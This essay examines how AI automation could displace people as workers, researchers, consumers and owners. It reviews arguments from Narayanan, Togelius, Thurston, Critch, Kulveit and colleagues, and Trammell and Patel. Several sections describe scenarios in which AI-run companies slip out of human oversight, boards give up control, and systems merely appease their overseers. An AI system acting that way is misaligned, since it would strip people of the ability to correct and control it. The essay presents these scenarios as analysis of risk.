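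Suppose the hospital's system seriously injures one patient in 10,000, and the average compensation is €500,000. Insurance then costs €50 a patient, plus the insurer's expenses and profit. An insurer with a million patients expects about 100 injuries a year, and if these are independent, the number will usually be between 80 and 120. But they may not be independent, because a bad update to a shared model could reach every hospital overnight, whereas doctors mostly make separate mistakes. If the update injured 5,000 patients before anyone noticed, the bill would be €2.5 billion instead of the usual €50 million. Insurers could respond by capping their cover or by insisting that hospitals install updates in stages. That would make insurance more expensive or less complete, but it wouldn't require a doctor to approve each plan.

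Making the company liable no matter who signed would also remove much of the reason to keep a moral crumple zone, but it deters harm only if harm costs the company more than prevention. SB 947 sets a civil penalty of $500 per violation. If a proper review costs $100, skipping it saves money whenever the chance of a penalty is below 20%. The law also lets plaintiffs seek punitive damages and lawyers' fees, which makes skipping the review riskier, and it puts the burden of proof on the employer once someone shows that the employer used such a system.

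Compensation doesn't give people everything they want from responsibility. A patient with a damaged nerve may want someone to explain what happened, to be sorry and to face consequences that a company can't pass on through its prices. Directors could do some of this if the law made them personally answerable for the systems they put in charge. As with the minister and the sentencing machine, this would leave a few people responsible for a very large number of decisions, which is fair only if they have effective authority over whether and how the company uses the system.

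### Companies run by AI

Narayanan calls a future in which AI systems own and run companies, and hire and fire people, "already dystopian". He argues that this would do catastrophic damage to human dignity and democratic governance whether or not the systems are aligned, meaning that they do what people want. He accuses people who treat this future as inevitable, and hope that alignment will make it safe, of being against safety. He wants policy and politics to prevent this future.

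The best argument against him starts from how companies work now. Suppose a system takes over the running of the bicycle company. The mechanics in Lisbon get their rotas six weeks ahead, the same rules apply to all of them, and anyone refused a day off is told why within a minute. Their previous manager gave the good shifts to his friends. People in large companies already take orders from executives they have never met. Those executives act for investment funds, whose savers may not know that they own the shares. If dignity at work means not being subject to somebody's whims, the mechanics may have gained some. A ban would also deprive people of safer brakes or cheaper medicines if AI-run companies made them.

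This argument is persuasive for a company that people own and an AI system runs, because the mechanics can look for another employer and the shareholders can replace the system. But alignment doesn't solve every problem even there, since a system that does what the owners want may work against the mechanics. Today, owners who want to cut wages illegally need managers willing to do it, and some managers refuse or tell a journalist. A perfectly obedient system would remove that obstacle, but one that refused unlawful orders might prevent the cuts more reliably than most managers would.

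Narayanan's objection is much harder to answer when an AI system owns a company rather than just managing it. If an AI system owned the bicycle company outright, no shareholder could replace it, and no person behind it would be accountable for what it did. An aligned owner might still treat the mechanics generously and spend its profits on things people need, but people could make it continue only through the power they have as workers, customers and voters. A legislature could let AI systems manage companies but require every company to have human owners who can dismiss the system. Those owners would need the time and information to use that power, or their authority would be as nominal as the hospital doctor's.

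## Human understanding and work valued because a person does it

Human owners can keep control of a company while machines do all its work. Julian Togelius wants people to keep some of the work too, at least in science, even if machines would do it better. Arguments for this often depend on somebody wanting a person to do the work or to understand the result, and a machine can't satisfy either wish by performing better.

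### Togelius's protest

In December 2025 Togelius attended a panel at the NeurIPS conference where speakers discussed replacing people at every level of research. He stood up and called this "evil". Pointing to the young researchers in the room, he said it would take away an activity they loved and a key source of meaning in their lives. He later wrote on his blog that he objects only to strong automation, which makes people redundant. He regards adding to humanity's knowledge as the most meaningful thing people can do.

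One objection was that machines might cure cancer sooner. Togelius answered that people would cure it eventually, and that a faster cure would not be worth having if people could never do science again. He accepted that some patients would die because of the delay. Others told him that automation was coming anyway, and he replied that a society can decide how to use the technology it develops. Another suggestion was that people could do science as a hobby. Hobbyists might still enjoy research, but working out what a machine has already found would not add to humanity's knowledge, which is what Togelius values most about science.

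When he repeated the argument on social media, most replies accused him of putting his own satisfaction ahead of patients' lives. One defender argued online that people were using the cure for cancer to win approval for the much broader goal of ending human intellectual effort. The defender added that even healthy, immortal people would be like pets in a terrarium if a superintelligence looked after them.

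Readers of that defence had good answers. They pointed out that nobody was proposing to forbid people to do research, whereas Togelius's position would restrict those who want to build machines that do it. One reader would respect anyone who accepted a higher risk of cancer for the sake of a meaningful life, but objected to imposing that choice on others. Another observed that most people never get to do research, so someone with a menial job and no say over anything would lose nothing and gain the cure.

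### What a slower cure would cost

Suppose a disease kills a million people a year and a cure would prevent half of those deaths. Researchers with AI assistants would take ten years to find it, machines working alone would take two, and trials would take another eight years in either case. If the researchers kept the work, patients would get the cure after 18 years instead of ten, and 4 million more people would die. If the world has 10 million researchers, that is two deaths for every five researchers who keep their role.

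*Automating science* (2026), an essay on why people do research, objects that no amount of computing can shorten clinical trials. In this example, the trials explain why a search that is five times as fast gets the cure to patients less than twice as fast. But they don't reduce the number of deaths caused by a slower search, because patients wait eight years for the trials either way. That number depends on how much sooner machines alone would find the cure than people working with machines. If people working with machines needed three years instead of ten, they would find the cure one year later than machines alone, and 500,000 more people would die. If there were also only a one-in-four chance that removing people would save that year, the expected number of additional deaths would be 125,000.

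Researchers' enjoyment of their work can hardly justify even the lowest figure, just as giving doctors something to treat wouldn't justify prolonging a disease. Togelius's stronger argument is that the delay ends when the cure arrives, while people who become redundant in science might remain so for good. He also thinks humanity should be in charge of its own progress, which matters to patients as well as researchers.

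A society could try to automate the search for cures and leave other sciences to people. This compromise would be hard to maintain, though, because a system that could do all medical research could probably do most of biology and chemistry too.

### Understanding as the aim of science

Another argument for keeping people in science is that answers were never its only purpose. The Fields Medalist William Thurston made the best-known case for this in his 1994 paper *On proof and progress in mathematics*. He asked how mathematicians advance *human understanding* of mathematics, because he thought that asking how they prove theorems already assumed too much. He wrote that people new to computers might print out the first 10,000 prime numbers and then discover that they had no use for the list, because they had wanted to understand something.

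Thurston saw the same wish in the controversy over the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by having a computer work through well over a thousand cases. They acknowledged that nobody could check the proof without a computer, and thought that a traditional proof might not exist. Thurston thought the controversy reflected mathematicians' wish to understand the proof as well as know that the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubt about the theorem.

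*Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (2026) argues that a proof no mathematician can understand doesn't contribute to what mathematicians are trying to do. By that standard, the manuscripts OpenAI released in October 2026 contribute to mathematics only as people come to understand them. *The meaning of doing mathematics* (2025) goes too far when it calls true statements that nobody understands "useless". If a machine proved that a faster method of encryption was secure, banks could use the method without anyone following the proof.

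But Thurston can't speak for all mathematicians. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that he was partly defending his own work against Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had criticised him for announcing a grand insight without fully publishing the proof. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, they warned that a mathematician of his extraordinary power should be careful about generalising from his own experience. Hanna and Larvor's *As Thurston Says* contrasts his essay with the views of equally distinguished mathematicians who use digital technology and describe their practice very differently.

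Thurston's experience is still useful evidence of what can happen when answers arrive too quickly. As a young man he worked on foliations, ways of dividing a space into layers, and rapidly proved several dramatic theorems. Within a couple of years, people were leaving the field. Mathematicians advised students not to enter it because Thurston was "cleaning it out", although he believed many interesting and approachable questions remained. He blamed his papers, which were hard for newcomers to follow, and a system that gives credit mainly for new theorems.

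A machine that proved theorems faster than Thurston did could empty many fields in this way. It might also write clearer papers than he did, which would remove one of the two causes he gave. The other would remain as long as universities reward mathematicians for proving things first.

Bergstrom and West, in *The AI Scientist*, similarly argue that the value of science as a whole lies in the human understanding that research creates, so papers are not its output in the way that television sets are the output of a television factory. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Could AI slow science?*, a July 2025 essay, note that the number of papers published each year grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress, by the measures they review, stayed constant or slowed. They compare using AI to bypass understanding with using a forklift at the gym to lift more weight, which doesn't make the driver stronger.

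### A drug that nobody can explain

The forklift comparison works if the aim is to get stronger, but not if somebody needs the weight moved. Suppose a machine designs a drug for heart failure. In a trial, 500 of the 10,000 patients who take the drug die within a year, compared with 1,000 of the 10,000 who take a placebo. A patient should probably take the drug even if neither the researchers nor the machine can explain how it works. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but John Vane didn't work out how it relieves pain and inflammation until the early 1970s.

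Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some fields are like this. They regard pure mathematics as an extreme case in which human understanding is the goal. They say people may mainly want a practical result in fields such as weather forecasting and materials synthesis. They think most research lies somewhere in between.

In *Computers can help us to do science, but they can’t understand it*, Oxford astrophysicist Héloïse Stevance describes science as seeing that something works, asking why, and then trying to make it fail. She would therefore keep investigating a drug after finding that it worked. She readily delegates work to computers. The sky survey she works on photographs so many stars and galaxies that comparing one night's pictures by eye would take her a year. But she became a scientist to understand the natural world, and writes that AI "can't understand it for me".

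Asking why a drug works can save lives as well as satisfy curiosity. Suppose the heart drug is fatal to people who lack a certain enzyme, about one person in 5,000. Only about two of the 10,000 patients who took it would lack the enzyme, and nobody would notice their deaths among the 500 other deaths. If doctors then gave the drug to 10 million people, it would kill about 2,000 of them. Researchers who knew how the drug worked could have predicted the danger and tested patients for the enzyme first.

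Human understanding can be valuable as a *means*, because it helps people notice errors or choose what to study next. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of astronomical models that put the Earth at the centre of the universe. These models predicted the planets' positions very well because astronomers kept adding small circles to the orbits whenever a prediction failed. Astronomers needed a simpler theory, rather than more accurate predictions, to put the Sun at the centre. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite an AI model that was trained on 10 million planetary orbits and learned to predict them without discovering the law of gravity.

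A reader objected that the essay was about the AI of July 2025, while AI company leaders were talking about very different future systems. The objection matters here because a system that outperformed scientists at everything would also be better at finding simple theories. It could discover how the heart drug worked and warn doctors about the enzyme. Human understanding would then no longer be needed to find the danger.

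Human understanding would be harder to replace where it is used to check AI. *The indiscriminate adoption of AI threatens the foundations of academia* (2026) warns that if researchers hand their thinking to chatbots, they will lose the expertise they need to supervise AI agents. *Automating science* imagines an extreme case, in which a machine does all future research. After a few decades, no human scientists would remain to vouch for the machine, and its users' grandchildren would have no good reason to trust it. They could not learn enough from books to judge it, because much scientific knowledge exists only in people who practise the science. The essay argues that chemistry books would become unintelligible if every chemist died.

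This is a good reason to keep some chemists. But a few thousand who repeat experiments, train successors and examine the machine's work might be enough, and they wouldn't have to discover anything.

They would also have to avoid overestimating how much they understood. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, Messeri and Crockett (2024) cite experiments in which people reported understanding a phenomenon better after learning that scientists understood it, although nobody had explained it to them. In other studies, people who had searched the internet mistook access to information for their own knowledge. Messeri and Crockett fear that AI will lead to science in which "we produce more but understand less". Scientists may also come to study mainly the questions that AI handles well, without noticing that they have stopped asking others.

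These experiments didn't measure what happens to a laboratory that relies on AI for years, so the loss of scientific understanding is a forecast. A laboratory could test for the illusion of understanding by having its researchers write down how they expect the heart drug to affect a new group of patients before they see the results. If their predictions were no better than a layperson's, the machine's fluent explanation would have given them only the feeling of understanding.

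People can also want understanding for its own sake. A machine can't then take the person's place, because people want a person to understand. If nobody understood why the heart drug worked, the patients would be just as healthy, but anyone curious about it would be left unsatisfied.

But people who want to understand something don't have to discover it themselves. A machine could find the mechanism and teach it to anyone interested, perhaps better than any professor. Thurston found joy in discovering new mathematics, but also in rediscovering old mathematics and learning a way of thinking from someone else. His argument therefore guarantees people a place in science as students, but Togelius wants them to contribute, which requires a different argument.

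### What happened to chess

Chess players have already been through something similar. In 1996, the world champion Garry Kasparov beat IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue, 4 to 2, but he lost the 1997 rematch 3½ to 2½. He had wondered whether sponsors would still pay for human tournaments, or whether people would play at all, once a machine could beat the champion.

Kasparov responded by having people and computers play together. In 1998 he played Veselin Topalov in a match where both used computers. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, but this one ended 3–3, because the machines made up for much of the difference between the players. In 2005 an online tournament let people and computers compete in any combination. Two American amateurs with three computers won it, ahead of grandmasters who also had machines. The amateurs were skilled at directing their programs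 and deciding which one to trust.

People called these teams *centaurs*, after the half-human, half-horse creatures of Greek myth. Kasparov and others saw them as a model for the whole labour market, in which a person working with a machine would outperform either alone.

But the programs kept improving. In 2017 the self-taught AlphaZero played 100 games against the best existing program without losing any. A person who overrules such a program is now much more likely to make the move worse than better. Susskind doubts that people contribute anything to a team with a machine. By the removal test, the human in a centaur team had a role in 2005 but no longer does.

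Office work has no fixed rules or final score, so the time this took in chess is a poor guide to how long it might take elsewhere. But chess does show that a human contribution can be decisive without being permanent.

By the end of 2022, human chess was more popular than at any time since Bobby Fischer played Boris Spassky for the world title in 1972, even though programs could easily beat the people playing it. Players train with these programs, and spectators follow a computer's assessment of every move. But tournament rules forbid players to consult a program during a game, and organisers search them for phones. Without that ban, players could copy a program's moves, and every game would become a contest between machines.

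### When people want a person

Susskind uses chess to illustrate the *preference limit* to automation, which comes from people's preference for human work. He gives three kinds of reasons for that preference:

- **Aesthetic reasons.** Visitors to the Sistine Chapel admire the ceiling partly because a man painted it.
- **Achievement reasons.** People enjoy watching others test the limits of human ability, and a race between two robots would probably attract less interest than one between the fastest runners.
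- **Empathy reasons.** A dying woman may want someone to feel her suffering with her. Machines have become good at recognising emotions, but Susskind sees no progress towards machines that feel them.

These reasons apply to less office work than professionals tend to think. Accountants and lawyers often say that clients value personal contact. Susskind replies that many people who used to visit an accountant only wanted to file a tax return, and switched to software when it could do that. The director of the bicycle company reads a report on Portugal to learn whether to open shops there, not to admire the analyst's achievement. A therapist's patients or a poet's readers are more likely to care whether a person did the work, and may pay extra if one did.

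Such preferences can also give way as machines improve. A patient might choose a human doctor over a machine that makes 5% fewer mistakes, then change her mind when the machine makes 90% fewer. Susskind thinks few people would still insist on a human if the alternative became good enough.

People might even come to prefer work done by a machine. In 1979 Douglas Hofstadter, a computer scientist, wrote that a program would have to wander the world and know joy, loneliness and grief before it could compose great music. Susskind suggests that future listeners might admire a piece because a machine composed it, drawing on everything people have ever recorded about their lives, which is more than any one person could experience.

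The preference also depends on knowing who did the work. A chess audience can watch the players, but a reader can't see whether a person or a program wrote a novel. If publishers could pass off machine-written novels as human ones, readers who wanted a human author couldn't be sure of getting one. Human novelists would then need something like the searches at chess tournaments, perhaps a trusted record of how they wrote each book.

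### Whether research could survive as a game

Some of these reasons also apply to research. The physicist Leonard Susskind (no relation) told Daniel Susskind that Einstein's work was beautiful because of how he reached his results. Einstein started from an idea a child could understand, that a person in an accelerating lift feels pressed to the floor as if by gravity, and built the general theory of relativity on it. People could keep admiring that kind of thinking, and might watch physicists compete at it.

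But a discovery can be made only once, while every chess game is new. Two people can play an exciting game without caring that a machine somewhere is playing a better one. Once a machine has explained how the heart drug works, no person can be the first to find out. A ban on machines would also be much harder to maintain in research than in chess, because one person who published a machine's answer would end the search for everybody, whereas a player who cheats with a phone ruins only one game.

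Researchers could always find questions that no machine had answered yet, because there is no limit to what one can ask. But if a machine could answer any of them in an hour, the ones still open would mostly be those that nobody had cared enough to ask.

The philosopher Bernard Suits considered this situation in *The Grasshopper* (1978). He defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could carry the ball to the hole by hand, but accepts a rule that requires a club because the rule makes golf possible. By this definition, most research today is not a game, because a scientist who wants to know how a drug works has no easier way to find out. Once a machine can supply the answer, a scientist who chooses to work it out without looking will be playing a game.

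Suits imagined a utopia in which machines meet every need and have solved every scientific problem. One inhabitant still wants to search for the truth, so he works on problems without looking up the answers, as people do with crosswords. Suits thought life in utopia would be worth living because of such games.

But at the end of the book, his hero has a troubling vision. Some of the inhabitants can't bear to think they are only playing, so they persuade themselves that houses built by people are better and that solved problems need solving again. They declare the computers enemies of humanity and ban them. Eventually, everyone believes that human carpentry and science are necessary for survival.

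The vision is uncomfortably close to what Togelius proposes, with the important difference that the inhabitants of Suits's utopia were deceiving themselves. If nobody builds the machine, Togelius's researchers really don't know the answers, and what they find out is new. But nobody in the utopia was ill. If a society goes without the machine so that its scientists stay necessary, the patients who wait longer for a cure bear the consequences, and many of them will not have agreed to that choice.

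In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), the legal philosopher John Danaher accepts that work may end and argues for a life of games. Players can develop skills, form friendships and achieve difficult things, even if nothing outside the game depends on the result. This is a reasonable answer for people who love the challenge of research, but it doesn't satisfy someone who wants to have helped cure a disease. In a later paper, Danaher and Sven Nyholm describe an "achievement gap", in which people lose the chance to achieve something at work because machines do the parts that matter.

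Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) asks whether even leisure would still have a point if people no longer needed jobs. They might plan to exercise or learn a language, but a pill could make them fit, and a sufficiently advanced technology could put the language directly into their brains. Bostrom replies that people could still enjoy activities for their own sake, or adopt goals that only their own effort can achieve, such as climbing a mountain on foot.

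Bostrom also thinks people could give each other purposes. If a boy wants his grandmother to teach him to play chess, a stronger teacher can't replace her, because he wants to learn from her. She passes the removal test without fooling herself or keeping a better machine from anyone else.

Research could survive in a similar way. Thurston wrote that mathematicians work partly for love of the subject, but that they also want one another's appreciation, like to help with one another's problems, and find it hard to stay excited about a topic no colleague shares. A group of them could go on explaining ideas to each other after machines had proved every theorem they cared about, provided they valued a good explanation as much as they now value being first. It is less certain that anyone would pay them. According to *Automating science*, governments fund research to support economic growth and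 policy decisions, and machines would then be supporting both.

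## People as consumers and owners

Even if nobody pays people for research or any other work, companies would still seem to need people to buy their products. Machines don't buy bicycles, so if a country dismissed all its workers, its companies might fill their warehouses and find no customers. If so, people have a secure role as consumers, because the economy would have no one else to serve.

A bicycle company needs human customers, since only people want to ride bicycles. It doesn't follow that a whole economy needs them, because companies also buy from each other. If households stopped spending, factories could switch from making bicycles to making machines for other factories.

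### A mine and a robot maker

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander described an extreme case of this in *Ascended Economy?* (2016). One company makes mining robots out of steel, and another uses the robots to produce steel. The two companies can keep trading and growing even if no one else wants steel or robots.

This example uses made-up numbers, with ore in place of steel. A robot in the mine digs 15 tonnes of ore a year, which sells for €1,000 a tonne. A robot in the factory builds six new robots a year, each from ten tonnes of ore. Every robot wears out after a year. The factory keeps a fifth of the robots it builds and sells the rest to the mine for €12,500 each.

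| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Robots working in the mine | 800 | 960 |
| Robots working in the factory | 200 | 240 |
| Ore sold to the robot maker | 12,000 tonnes for €12m | 14,400 tonnes for €14.4m |
| Robots built | 1,200 | 1,440 |
| Robots sold to the mine | 960 for €12m | 1,152 for €14.4m |
| Mine's profit after replacing worn-out robots | €2m | €2.4m |
| Robot maker's profit, counting the robots it keeps | €0.5m | €0.6m |
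| Sales to households | 0 | 0 |

Both companies grow by 20% a year without paying a wage or selling anything to a person. National accounts would show output of €15 million in the first year and €18 million in the second, all of it investment. A lack of human customers therefore can't by itself stop an automated economy from growing.

The example assumes that ore and energy are plentiful and that the owners take out no profit. If the owners spent all of the first year's €2.5 million profit on themselves, the companies could only replace their worn-out robots, and growth would stop. If they spent half of it, the companies would grow by 10% and a twelfth of output would go to people. The owners therefore decide how much of the economy's output serves people. The accounts show only that such a loop could continue, and they don't explain why anyone would start one.

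Alexander raises this problem himself. The first companies had to sell to people, and later ones sold to those companies, so every chain of sales should lead back to a person. Likewise, he thinks people should always be the "stockholders of last resort". A rich person could pay to set up a loop of companies that served nobody, but would have no reason to.

Alexander thinks people could still drop out of the economy by accident. Two pricing algorithms once drove the price of a book on fly genetics above $20 million by reacting to each other. Small errors could also build up along a chain of companies. If each of 100 companies kept 99% of its work in line with what the next one needed, and the losses multiplied, only about 37% of the work at the far end would serve the person at the beginning. He doesn't expect an economy like this, because he thinks superintelligence would transform the world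 before one could develop.

A reply from the same year, *Mises Defeats the Robot Overlords* (2016), argues that robots can't multiply without human approval if people own the raw materials. It attributes any remaining problem to badly defined property rights, as when farmers overgraze public land. An owner of ore could refuse to sell it, but one who has told a system to sell to the highest bidder has approved every later sale in advance and may not notice where the ore is going.

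### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021) imagines a future in which people lose control of companies even though they own them throughout. Software that advises managers soon becomes good enough to manage their staff directly, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies, in industries such as construction and utilities, trade increasingly with each other, until together they can operate without input from companies outside the group. Critch calls this network the *production web*.

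People benefit from the production web at first. The workers leave with generous retirement packages, and everyone can buy cheap goods. But deals happen too quickly for human-run banks, so the companies switch to digital currencies, which leave regulators with no records to audit. Board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or "merely appeasing" them. The courts are little help because antitrust law focuses on harm to consumers, who seem to be thriving. By the time people are sure something is wrong, they depend on the production web too much to stop it, and it eventually uses up the farmland, water and oxygen they need.

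In another version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In a third, banks automate instead of losing the companies' business. Whichever company takes each step, the outcome is the same because competition to produce keeps pushing towards it. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, which will get there even if one member wanders off for a while or someone else takes the lead.

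The story is puzzling if each company's system does what its shareholders want, since shareholders presumably don't want to suffocate. Critch's explanation is that consulting the board slows a company down, so each board loosens its own control by telling its system to consult it less often, while wishing other boards would stop doing the same.

How much pressure owners face depends on what it costs to keep serving people. Suppose two groups of owners start with equal wealth and earn the same returns, but one reinvests everything while the other spends 5% of its income on itself. By the time the first group's wealth has grown 1,000-fold, the second group's has grown about 700-fold. The second group then has about two-fifths of the total, down from half, and can afford far more than at the start. Competition of this kind would take a very long time to drive out owners who look after people.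 Critch's outcome is more plausible if speed brings a decisive advantage, as it might in a war, or if boards lose the ability to take their money back.

### Why institutions have served people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument from companies to governments and culture. It starts from the idea that institutions have served people partly because they depended on them. Institutions needed people's labour to produce goods and tax revenue, their spending to keep companies in business, and their consent, since no government can last if too many voters, officials and soldiers refuse to support it. People could withhold all three. Mechanics could strike, customers could shop elsewhere and soldiers could refuse to fire on a crowd.

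Machines can weaken all three needs. A strike achieves little if machines can do the work, and a boycott achieves little if companies mostly sell to each other, as the mine and the robot maker do. If software collects the taxes and drones patrol the streets, a government can manage without many of the people who might have disobeyed it. No AI system has to rebel or seek power for this to happen, since at each point somebody chooses the machine because it is cheaper or better.

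These losses can reinforce each other. Companies that no longer need workers can use their profits to lobby for laws that suit them, and a government that depends on those companies' taxes has reason to listen. People may also get much of their news, art and companionship from AI systems, which could influence what they think of the change. Kulveit and colleagues expect the result to be effectively irreversible, because people would have lost the means they used to correct their institutions.

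The argument holds if even part of institutions' good behaviour depended on their need for people, and strikes and elections are good evidence that some of it did. It is harder to know how much good behaviour would remain without that need.

### The comparison with oil states

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025) predict that governments and companies that earn their money from AI will lose their financial reason to invest in people. They call this the *intelligence curse* and base the prediction on governments that already depend relatively little on their citizens' work. A government funded by taxes on wages benefits from schools, roads and courts because these make its citizens more productive, while one funded by oil doesn't need most of its citizens' work to support itself. Economists have found that countries rich in natural resources tend to have slower growth and more poverty, which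 they call the resource curse.

But governments with similar resource wealth have treated their people very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both received slightly over $8,000 a year per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and both had long-ruling autocrats. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to nine in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell from 263 to 109. Norway, which was a stable democracy with little corruption when it found oil, has saved more than $300,000 per citizen in a national fund.

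Money that doesn't come from citizens' work therefore doesn't determine how a government treats them. It seems to matter more whether citizens could already hold their rulers to account when the money arrived, or could threaten them afterwards. Drago and Laine attribute the welfare systems of Oman and most other Gulf monarchies partly to credible threats of revolt. They doubt such threats would work after AGI, because surveillance and autonomous drones could make an uprising hopeless. If they are right, countries would have to follow Norway's example and build strong institutions before AGI arrives.

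The comparison with Equatorial Guinea may understate the danger, because even its ruler needs human soldiers and officials. But many of the countries developing AI already have courts, elections and a free press, so the danger there may be smaller than the comparison suggests. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied only 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, so those governments still have time to prepare.

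### Whether owners and voters would keep control

The most direct reply to Kulveit and colleagues is that the income workers lose would go to the owners of capital, who are people. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which its author calls very rough notes, adds that this would hold even if AI systems earned wages. Developers could copy the systems so easily that competition would push their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax anything above that. People would still have most of the money, so they would decide what the economy produced. Aligned systems could invest for them and warn them if they were losing control.

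The notes also express doubt that competition could disempower the few dozen people who run the leading countries and AI companies, since they would have truthful advisers and strong reasons to cooperate. A guess in the notes is that everyone being disempowered even though AI is aligned is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. A commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment* likewise found it hard to believe that no shareholder, taxpayer or corrupt politician would get rich and choose what to consume.

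This is a strong reply to the claim that everybody would lose influence. But according to the notes themselves, only a small fraction of people may own significant capital, so most people could still lose influence.

Ordinary people might keep some influence if each had an AI representative to bargain, invest and lobby for them. *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* objects that a company's systems can share information and work as one, while representatives of people with different aims may struggle to coordinate. For example, noise from a factory might cost each of 10,000 neighbours €100 a year, while a lawsuit to stop it would cost €50,000. No representative would pay for the lawsuit alone, and each would gain by leaving it to the others. If they could make binding agreements, €5 from each would be enough. Neighbours rarely manage to reach such an agreement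 now, but their AI representatives might negotiate one in seconds, so it is not clear that the companies would gain more from AI than the neighbours would.

Pensioners and people who live on investments also have influence without having jobs. Pensioners vote in large numbers, and the bicycle company's retired founder can still affect its plans. But they live among workers who have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves. The officials who pay pensions hope to receive one, and the judges who protect the founder's shares may own some too. This shows that a minority can keep its influence after it stops working, but not that everyone could do so at once.

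People might also resist long before machines could replace them. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios for including only feedback that makes the risks worse and leaving out conflict and collective action. People react to expectations as well as events. If customers expect a sound bank to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. The expectation of AGI could similarly provoke a social upheaval, which Jedlička calls a *social singularity*, before AGI exists.

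This is a good reason to doubt any forecast in which people calmly watch themselves become irrelevant. But resistance has to come early enough, because a strike works best while employers still need the strikers. In one version of Critch's story, people ask governments to shut down the production web, but by then a shutdown would take a civil war. Jedlička offers historical parallels as illustrations rather than predictions, and they can't show whether people would act in time or get what they wanted.

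### Owners who delegate every decision

If people keep legal control, they may still let machines make the decisions. A founder might own all of a bicycle company and let an AI system run it without ever consulting her. Whether she still has a role depends on what the system does for her. If it pays her dividends, removing her would change whom the company serves. If it avoids risky markets because she hates losses, removing her would also change the company's decisions.

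But if the system reinvests every euro forever, as the mine and the robot maker do, removing the owner would change only the name on the share register. She would own the company but have no role in it. Ownership guarantees a role only if the company pays the owner, considers her wishes or lets her intervene.

Receiving dividends doesn't give a shareholder effective authority. She might find it hard to dismiss the company's AI system if the company couldn't operate without it, or if every available replacement ran on the same model.

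Many savers already delegate their votes by investing through funds, whose managers usually vote on their behalf, often without knowing what they want. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) proposes using language models to represent individual shareholders. The models could infer each person's preferences and study proposals that few people have time to read. A saver who could choose and replace such a representative might have more influence than one who leaves the vote to a fund manager. Delegation to a machine can therefore strengthen owners' control as well as weaken it, but it does not help people who own no shares.

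### How concentrated ownership could become

In 2013, the economist Thomas Piketty argued that without strong redistribution, inequality tends to grow over generations because the rich save more and earn higher returns. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about a fully automated future. They explain that a worker with two hands gets little use from a third hammer, so when the rich accumulated more capital, each piece of it earned less, while workers became more valuable and wages rose. Robots that need no workers would remove this check on inequality.

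The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and apparently well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. In 2022, 42% of Americans owned no shares. The poorer half hold about half their wealth in housing, which would contribute little to an automated economy. Trammell and Patel suggest that if nearly all income came from capital, the coefficient for income could settle at around 0.95. The highest income coefficient on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

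The wealth gap between owners might also keep growing. Suppose one family has €10 million, earns 6% a year and reinvests it all. Another has €100,000, earns 4% and reinvests half. After 50 years, the first has about €184 million and the second about €269,000. The second family is richer than before, but the first family's wealth has grown from 100 times the second's to nearly 700 times. If both want the same piece of land, the second is even less likely to get it. The economy would still produce for human consumers, but mostly for the wealthy few.

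Several things that now limit such gaps could also disappear. New entrepreneurs sometimes become richer than the heirs to old fortunes, but this would stop if machines that the rich already owned did the entrepreneurs' work. Small investors usually can't buy shares in private companies, which hold 19% of American corporate capital, up from 8% in 2000. Poor countries have been catching up by putting their workers to better use, which would no longer help if machines did the work. Trammell and Patel conclude that a global, highly progressive tax on capital or capital income would be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality, unless the rich became unusually generous.

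The conclusion depends on how completely machines replace people. Trammell and Patel accept that labour's share of income could even rise if some essential tasks still needed human workers. Economic Forces' reply, *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (January 2026), discusses both the disappearance of labour's share and the case for the tax. It notes that the scenario combines many separate questions, such as how fast equipment wears out, who really pays a tax and whether countries would cooperate. Wear alone can decide the outcome, because if the robots in the mine and the factory lasted ten months instead of a year, they would only just replace themselves and neither company would grow.

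Economists can partly test the premise. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital has not been a close substitute for labour, at least in the United States. This supports their view of the past but doesn't show when that will change. Forethought's *Will automation cause runaway inequality?*, an interview with Trammell, discusses how to measure whether capital is becoming self-replicating. One sign would be how growth responds to better technology. If every robot in the mine and the factory did 10% more work, the two companies would grow by 32% a year from then on, instead of 20%. In an economy that still depends on workers, one such improvement raises output but doesn't permanently speed up growth. Trammell and Patel point out that the most advanced economies have grown at a roughly steady rate for centuries despite constant improvements,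 so their capital hasn't yet been self-replicating.

If people could no longer live on wages, those without capital would need governments to tax those who have it. They could vote for such a tax, but by then the government might depend on the owners of capital for nearly all its revenue and need very little from anyone else. People without capital would have a better chance of getting the tax, or a share in the machines, while employers and governments still needed their work.
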